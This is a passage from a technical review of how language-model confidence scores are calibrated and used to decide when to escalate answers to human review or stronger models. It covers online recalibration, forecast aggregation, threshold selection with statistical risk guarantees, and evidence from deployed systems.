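The last exception is questions reworded without changing the answer, by renaming objects, reordering facts or adding irrelevant details. The old labels still applied to these questions, and maps fitted directly to those labels did better than probe-based maps in four of six comparisons, with no clear difference in the other two. A probe's predictions are a substitute for labels, so there is little reason to use them when real labels are available.

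### Updating a map as outcomes arrive

If outcomes become known soon after each answer, the developer can keep correcting the map. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a method for systems that combine answers from several models. The method keeps a separate correction for each model in each of three bands of stated confidence: below 1/3, from 1/3 to 2/3, and above 2/3.

For each band, the software tracks the model's recent accuracy and its recent average confidence. After each outcome, each average becomes 96% of its old value plus 4% of the latest observation, so the averages mostly reflect the last 25 answers or so in that band. The correction factor is accuracy divided by confidence. If a model has recently been right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 0.90, the factor is 0.67, and a new score of 0.90 becomes 0.60.

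A band with few answers gives an unreliable factor, so the software blends it with the model's overall factor:

factor used = [n/(n + 100)] × band factor + [100/(n + 100)] × overall factor

Here n is the number of outcomes observed in the band. The weights have the same form as those in a Bayesian estimate of a success rate with a prior worth 100 trials. Armstrong derives no posterior, however, and calls the result a credibility-weighted blend. The formula also shrinks the correction factor rather than the confidence score, and a factor below 1 pulls scores toward 0 instead of toward a centre such as 0.5.

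With long-run averages, the band factors for population A would be 0.83 and 0.92, giving scores of 0.79, 0.67 and 0.55, all within two points of the true accuracies. But with an average over about 25 answers, the measured accuracy in the top band would vary with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the top group's adjusted score would fall below the 0.75 threshold roughly a quarter of the time. A shorter memory adapts faster to new tasks, but it makes escalation less steady when nothing has changed.

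Armstrong let the method learn on one set of questions, then switched nine models to another set without resetting the corrections. The table gives the ECE on the new questions, where the corrections kept updating.

| Old questions | New questions | Raw ECE | ECE with MARGIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | BigCodeBench, hard subset | 0.668 | 0.130 |
| MBPP (coding) | BigCodeBench, hard subset | 0.668 | 0.119 |
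| MMLU, science and mathematics | MMLU-Pro, business | 0.187 | 0.029 |
| GSM8K | MATH | 0.262 | 0.035 |

These are large improvements over raw confidence, but any method that learns from the new outcomes should improve on it. The fairer comparison is with five other methods that received the same outcomes, and MARGIN had a lower ECE than all of them after both changes of coding task. The closest was a Platt map that updates after every answer, with ECEs of 0.153 and 0.134. On MMLU-Pro, the difference between MARGIN and the Platt map (0.029 against 0.032) was too small to be conclusive.

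The settings probably explain much of MARGIN's advantage over three of the other methods, which use each model's last 200 answers. The new coding set has only 144 tasks, so at the end of the test at least 56 of those 200 answers still came from the old, easier tasks. When every method started on BigCodeBench with no history, these three and the Platt map each had an ECE 0.04 to 0.09 lower than MARGIN's. Armstrong didn't tune any of the methods and doesn't claim that memory length explains the reversal, but the pattern fits that explanation.

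Removing the shrinkage (the blending step) made no demonstrable difference on the four changes in the table. In two further tests, which kept the same tasks but applied stricter checks to decide which programs counted as right, ECE was lower without blending. Using one confidence band instead of three also made little difference. The evidence therefore supports frequent updating with new outcomes much more than it supports this form of shrinkage.

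The method also needs outcomes for all the answers. When the software received outcomes only for the model with the highest adjusted confidence on each task, ECE on BigCodeBench rose by 0.30 to 0.34, because the software had too few outcomes from rarely chosen models to keep their corrections up to date.

Correcting each model's confidence separately made comparisons between models more reliable. Across 18 models on BigCodeBench, those with higher average confidence tended to pass fewer tests, with a correlation of −0.69. When one model was right and another wrong on the same task, the more confident one was right only 42% of the time. Applying a single increasing map to all the models would have left those comparisons almost unchanged. With separate corrections, the more confident model was right 63% of the time.

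### Forecasts that need stretching

All the corrections so far lower scores that are too high, but some probabilities need to be moved further from 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the average of many people's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. Because the scale stops at 100%, random errors in a forecast near that end have more room to go down than up, so averaging pulls the result inward. Each person is also cautious because they know only part of the evidence, while the group as a whole knows more.

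The second effect can be large. Suppose an event starts out at 50%, and each of three forecasters has a different, independent clue that is three times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each forecaster should say 75%, so the average is also 75%. Someone with all three clues would have odds of 27 to 1, or 96%, and the linear-in-log-odds formula with a slope of 3 makes this correction. But if all three forecasters had seen the same clue, 75% would already be right, and the correction would create a 21-point error. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so the right slope has to come from outcomes or from knowledge of how much evidence the forecasters share.

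Repeated runs of one language model share their training and often find the same web pages, so there may be less reason to push their average away from 50%. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested shrinking the average toward 50% instead, using a system that searches the web and forecasts each event several times. The system averaged the log-odds from the runs and multiplied the result by a number that could fall below 1 when the runs disagreed. Cross-validation on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real events, gave a multiplier of 1, meaning no shrinkage.

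Averaging log-odds already gives bolder forecasts than averaging probabilities when the runs lean the same way. For example, runs of 0.60 and 0.98 average to 0.79 as probabilities, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.90. In Murphy's test, averaging log-odds was slightly more accurate than averaging probabilities.

Murphy also tried Platt scaling and a hierarchical version that gives each source of questions its own offset, with a penalty on large offsets. Neither produced a clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, both produced small gains on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score): 0.7 points for Platt scaling and 1.0 for the hierarchical version. Near an index of 70, one point corresponds to a change of about 0.006 in the Brier score. The gains rose to 1.5 and 1.8 points when the system had no access to the crowd's forecast. A good crowd forecast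 probably corrects some of the errors that a map would.

Simple maps did no better with a different forecaster on the same benchmark. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a GPT-5.1 system that searches the web and had a Brier score of 0.152. James–Stein shrinkage lowered the score by 0.9%, and Platt scaling raised it by 1.7%. Platt scaling can leave forecasts unchanged if that fits best, so the worse score probably means that constants fitted to one set of outcomes didn't suit the test questions.

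Averaging ten runs of the system did much better, lowering the Brier score by 6.6%. The researchers' own method lowered it by 9.3%, using a second model trained to read the forecasts for a group of logically related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% or at least 5%, and revise them together. The second model also read the reasoning behind each forecast, and without it the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the reasoning, which a map of the probabilities could not have used.

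## Experiments on escalation decisions

Few experiments measure whether a better-calibrated score leads to better escalation, and most of those replay stored answers. Such replays show which answers a rule would have accepted, but not how a working system would have performed with it.

### Higher accuracy from accepting fewer answers

The olympiad audit in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* applies a threshold of 0.7 to its 23,391 candidate answers, first with the raw scores and then with the isotonic ones. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the audit's percentages.

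| Scores | Candidates accepted | Accuracy of accepted candidates | Errors accepted, per 1,000 candidates | Right answers escalated, per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75% | 59% | about 308 | about 76 |
| Isotonic | 14% | 91% | about 13 | about 391 |

Accuracy among the accepted candidates rose by 32 points, mainly because the operating point changed. Isotonic regression left the ranking almost unchanged, so a higher threshold on the raw scores would have accepted almost the same 14%.

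The new operating point may still be better. The map removes 61% of the candidates from the accepted set, and the audit's percentages imply that about 52% of those were right. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.7 means that an error costs about 3.3 times as much as a review. Acting on one of the removed candidates would then cost as much as 1.6 reviews on average, so escalating it costs less. But the researchers could instead have used the labels they fitted the map with to choose a better raw threshold.

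The researchers call the sweep descriptive and didn't test the threshold in a complete system. The scores are for the copies' private proposals. When the most confident copy then addressed the others, its public answer differed from its private one in 20.4% of cases. Of these changes, 17.4% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 25.7% did the reverse. A threshold on the private proposals therefore doesn't control the error rate of the public answers. Stopping a discussion early or bringing in a person would also change what the other copies read next, and the researchers didn't rerun the discussions to measure this.

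### When most answers share the top score

Dey and colleagues tested their maps on review decisions by assigning a loss of 1 to an error and a loss of c to a perfect review. The system therefore accepts answers that score at least 1 − c, which is 0.90 when c = 0.10. Refitting Qwen's map for harder MATH problems lowered its highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers the system accepted at that threshold fell from 73.0% to zero.

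Isotonic regression can cause this kind of jump because it gives many answers the same score. All the answers accepted before the refit scored between 0.900000 and 0.900015, so they almost certainly shared the top step of the fitted function. When that step dropped by 0.0005, they all fell below the threshold.

For every 1,000 answers, reviewers would have 730 more to check. If the new score is right, this hardly changes the expected cost, because acting on those 730 answers would cost 73.4 in errors and reviewing them would cost 73.0. But if their true accuracy is 95%, reviewing them would cost 36.5 more than acting on them, and if it is 85%, reviewing them would cost 36.5 less. An operator would need about 1.5 million labels to tell an accuracy of 0.8995 from one of 0.9000, so the difference between the two scores is a poor reason to change the policy. It makes more sense to check whether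 many answers score close to the threshold and, if they do, to label a sample of them.

Llama's refitted map also sent every answer to review, although it had lowered the squared error. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, maps fitted to a probe of the model's internal activations led to a higher loss than accepting every answer for two of the four models when c was 0.50. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the probe-based map for Mistral accepted no answers when c was 0.05. For Llama on ARC, the probe's own predictions led to a higher decision loss than a simpler score-based predictor at every cost tested.

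The researchers also compared two ways of using the same labels. One method applied their isotonic map and then fitted a threshold to the adjusted scores, while the other fitted a threshold directly to the original scores. The direct method had a lower average review loss in 23 of 24 settings.

This may be partly because an order-preserving map adds no new cutoffs, and the ties it creates remove some of the original ones. Having fewer cutoffs to choose from can protect against overfitting a small sample, but it can also exclude the best cutoff.

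The original score in this test had already been recalibrated, leaving little for another map to correct, so the comparison provides little evidence about badly overconfident raw scores. Dey and colleagues call the result descriptive, without a formal test of the difference.

### When the model decides whether to escalate

In some systems, the language model itself chooses whether to act or ask a person, and no software compares a score with a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied this choice in eight models, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

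Most prompts included a statistic from a decision tree trained on the records, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made its prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy in the statistic to see how each model's escalation rate changed. They fitted a straight line to these rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold.

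To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers measured how often it escalated without the statistic, then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. The resulting self-estimates, mentioned earlier, averaged 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was 75% to 80%. The method is indirect, since a model may escalate for other reasons when it has no statistic.

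Large errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, but its self-estimates ranged from 38 points too low in one loan condition to 27 points too high in one comment condition. A map that corrected only its average confidence would barely change these estimates.

The implicit thresholds varied even more. The last column of the table shows the error cost that would justify each threshold under the cost rule.

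| Model | Implicit threshold | Justified if an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite cost |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above a 50% escalation rate even when the stated accuracy is 100%. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts gave no costs. But an operator who switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious system without changing any setting.

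Self-estimates didn't predict the thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, at 97%, but was one of the two most cautious models. Lowering its confidence would correct its self-estimate but presumably make it escalate even more.

The researchers then tried to move two models toward the best policy for cases where an error is four times as bad as an escalation. Under this policy, a model should escalate when the stated accuracy is below 75% and act when it is above. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

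| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Statistic and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Statistic and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Statistic, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it also reasoned at length. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen then escalated too rarely. Each change helped GPT-5-mini on its own, perhaps because the model does some reasoning even at its lowest setting.

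Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. The trained model chose correctly at least 98.3% of the time on every dataset and with every wording of the costs. It made no errors on the film data, which the researchers had left out of training.

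However, the researchers scored these choices against the accuracy stated in the prompt, so the results show that a model can learn to apply a threshold to a probability it receives, but not that it can estimate the probability. When they removed the stated accuracy, the fine-tuned model invented one, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. Its share of right choices fell to about 84% across all the cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. The threshold at that ratio is 75%, so the invented accuracy was nearly always high enough for the model to act.

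### Signals that rescaling can't repair

In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) tested a system that escalates to a different search method instead of to a person. The system first answers from an ordinary document search and computes a confidence score from the wording of that answer. The score is a weighted sum of five features, such as hedging phrases and the number of names and figures, with weights that Lathkar set by hand. If the score is below 0.65, the system tries again with a slower search that follows links between people, places and other entities.

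On 1,800 questions from four datasets, low confidence had an average AUROC of 0.478, slightly worse than chance, for identifying the questions that the slower search would answer better. No strictly increasing map of the confidence scores can change that figure, and reversing their order raises it only to 0.522. Isotonic regression would give nearly every answer the same score, as it did with Gemma's mathematics answers.

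The average combines patterns that differ by type of question. On MuSiQue questions that require three linked facts, the slower search was more likely to help when the first answer sounded confident. High confidence predicted this benefit with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.42 on questions about a single fact. A useful rule therefore has to account for the type of question, which a function of the confidence score alone can't do.

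Lathkar trained a classifier on 200 labelled questions, using the confidence score and the number of linked facts each question seemed to need. The classifier's benefit depended on what the system did after escalating. When the slower search used a poorly chosen sub-question, replacing the wording-based score with the classifier changed the average answer score from 0.222 to 0.221. When the search used the full question, the answer score rose from 0.385 to 0.426. Using the slower search for every question scored 0.472, so selective escalation required fewer searches but gave worse answers.

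These small differences warrant some caution because the preprint describes the classifier as a gradient-boosted model in one place and a logistic regression in another. It also reports an AUROC of 0.483 for the wording-based score in the main text.

Lathkar's label also differs from the one in most calibration studies, because it records whether the slower search gave a better answer rather than whether the first answer was wrong. Both searches can fail on the same question, in which case escalation is wasted. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) evaluates these two targets separately for systems that pass questions from a small model to a large one. The small model's uncertainty is related to the large model's chance of success only indirectly, through the difficulty of the question, and the study found that this relation was modest.

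Other signals do identify wrong answers, but some are worse than chance on some datasets. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) tests three signals by escalating answers in the order each signal gives and averaging the accuracy over all escalation rates. The table shows results for two of the signals, averaged over three models.

| Questions | Random order | Total uncertainty | R(x) | Wrong answers first |
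|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.865 | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.963 |
| SimpleQA | 0.626 | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.728 |
| OpenNQ | 0.834 | 0.868 | 0.827 | 0.936 |
| AmbigInst | 0.924 | 0.963 | 0.910 | 0.986 |

Total uncertainty achieved 53% of the possible gain over random escalation on TriviaQA but only 19% on SimpleQA. R(x) did nearly as well as total uncertainty on TriviaQA but worse than random escalation on OpenNQ and AmbigInst, so an operator who tested it only on TriviaQA would not have seen these failures. Applying a strictly increasing map to either score wouldn't change any of these results.

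### Choosing a threshold from labelled outcomes

An operator can choose the threshold directly from labelled answers, without interpreting scores as probabilities. The aim is to accept as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a limit. A simple approach is to pick the lowest threshold that meets the limit in a labelled sample. But the observed error rate varies by chance, so a threshold whose true error rate is slightly above the limit would still meet it in nearly half of all samples.

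In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) account for this chance variation with a method called selection with guaranteed risk. They apply it to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, but the same steps work for answers from a language model.

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among accepted answers, such as 25%, and the acceptable chance that the method will fail to meet it, such as 5%.

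2. Collect held-out labels from the population where the system will operate.

3. List the candidate thresholds. For each one, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.

4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate for each threshold. This is the highest rate at which a sample with so few errors would still be reasonably likely. To allow for trying several thresholds, divide the acceptable chance of failure by the number of candidates and use the result as the meaning of "reasonably likely".

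5. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers among those whose upper bound is within the limit. If there is none, escalate everything.

Suppose the operator has labels for all 1,000 answers in population A and considers each of its three raw scores as a threshold. Splitting a 5% chance of failure equally across the three candidates gives each bound a 1.67% chance of failure. A threshold of 0.95 accepts 500 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The upper bound on its error rate is about 24%, which is below the 25% limit, so it passes. A threshold of 0.80 accepts 800 answers, of which 205 are wrong, so its observed error rate is already above 25%. The operator therefore sets the threshold at 0.95.

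With 100 labelled answers in the same proportions, a threshold of 0.95 would accept 50 answers, 10 of them wrong. The observed error rate is still 20%, but the upper bound is now about 35%, so the system has to escalate everything. The operator would need roughly 700 labels in these proportions for the threshold to pass.

Shrinking the scores first makes no difference, because the candidate thresholds move with the scores and accept the same answers. The method needs a score that ranks answers well, but the score doesn't have to be calibrated.

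The guarantee holds for any such score and any distribution of outcomes, provided the labelled and future answers are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information about them. In practice, the mix of questions, the model, the prompt and the way the software computes scores must stay the same, and the labels must be right. If the questions in population A changed to the hard ones described earlier, 30% of the accepted answers would be wrong, above the limit of 25%. The guarantee applies to accepted answers only on average, so one type of question can have a much higher error rate than the rest.

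A less strict method accepts more answers using the same labels. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) set a limit α on the error rate among accepted answers. At each threshold, an accepted error counts as 1 − α, an accepted right answer as −α, and an escalated answer as zero. The average over the whole labelled sample is zero or less exactly when the observed error rate among accepted answers is at most α.

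Lin and Dong add a margin of (1 − α)/(n + 1), where n is the number of labels. This has about the same effect as adding one imaginary wrong answer to the accepted set. They choose the lowest threshold at which the total is zero or less, and require every stricter candidate threshold to pass too, so that one lucky result isn't enough. In the example with 100 labels from population A, this method would accept the answers scored 0.95, while selection with guaranteed risk would escalate everything.

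Lin and Dong prove that the error rate meets the limit as the number of labels grows, which is a weaker guarantee than meeting it at any particular sample size. They tested an error limit of 15% with two open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the average error rate was 14.3% and the system kept 46.2% of its answers. On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, the average error rate was 13.8% and the system kept 58.7%. A method with a stricter confidence bound kept about 6 percentage points fewer answers on CoQA and 7 fewer on MedMCQA. Because the error rates are averages, some individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

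An operator who escalates cases to a stronger model can limit the loss compared with using that model throughout. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this for a cheap model that judges answers and passes uncertain cases to a stronger judge. The operator runs both judges on a small labelled sample of the intended work to choose a confidence threshold for escalation. If no threshold qualifies, the stronger judge takes every case. With about 100 labels, the more cautious version of the rule accepts a threshold only if the combined system does worse than the stronger judge on almost none of the items.

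These thresholds become unreliable if the system learns from its reviewers. Each update changes the model, so the old labels no longer describe its errors, and the new labels come mainly from cases difficult enough to escalate. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) handles this by weighting past labels differently and recalculating the threshold as the model changes. On four datasets covering language, vision, driving and robotics, the method needed 25% to 81% fewer human reviews than the alternatives tested.

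Their guarantee assumes that cases arrive independently from an unchanging population and that the reviewer is always right. It also limits errors as a share of all decisions, including those made by people. If the system acted on the top group in population A and a perfect reviewer decided the rest, the error rate would be 10% of all decisions but 20% of those the system made. An operator comparing two guarantees has to check which rate each one limits.

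### Evidence from deployed systems

Public evidence from escalation systems in everyday use appears scarce. None of the studies above compares a live system's errors and review workload before and after a change of map. Such a comparison would need labels for a random sample of the accepted answers.

Some research comes closer to practical use but still relies on stored data or simulation. *LLM Performance Predictors* chooses its threshold for content moderation on held-out data. The best value was consistently near 0.5, within a search range of 0.35 to 0.70. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study a rule that accepts high scores, rejects low ones and sends those between its two thresholds to a person. They show mathematically and in simulations that additional reviews eventually bring little benefit, but they don't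 measure how real reviewers perform.

An untested confidence threshold can send many correct classifications to human review. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) tests factory inspection software that sends images of surface defects to a person when the classifier's confidence is below 0.90, a value that the researchers didn't optimize. The rule sent 237 of the 270 test images to review, including both that the classifier got wrong. The classifier had labeled the other 235 correctly.

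The classifier was underconfident, with over 99% accuracy on the 237 images that scored below 0.90. Linear shrinkage toward 0.5 with k = 0.6 would have sent all 270 images to review. A threshold of 0.90 implies that one error is as bad as ten reviews, but the 237 reviews prevented only two errors. They would be worthwhile only if one error were as bad as more than about 118 reviews. The 33 accepted images were all classified correctly, but that is too few to rule out a 10% error rate in longer use, and the researchers say the system still needs testing in real production.
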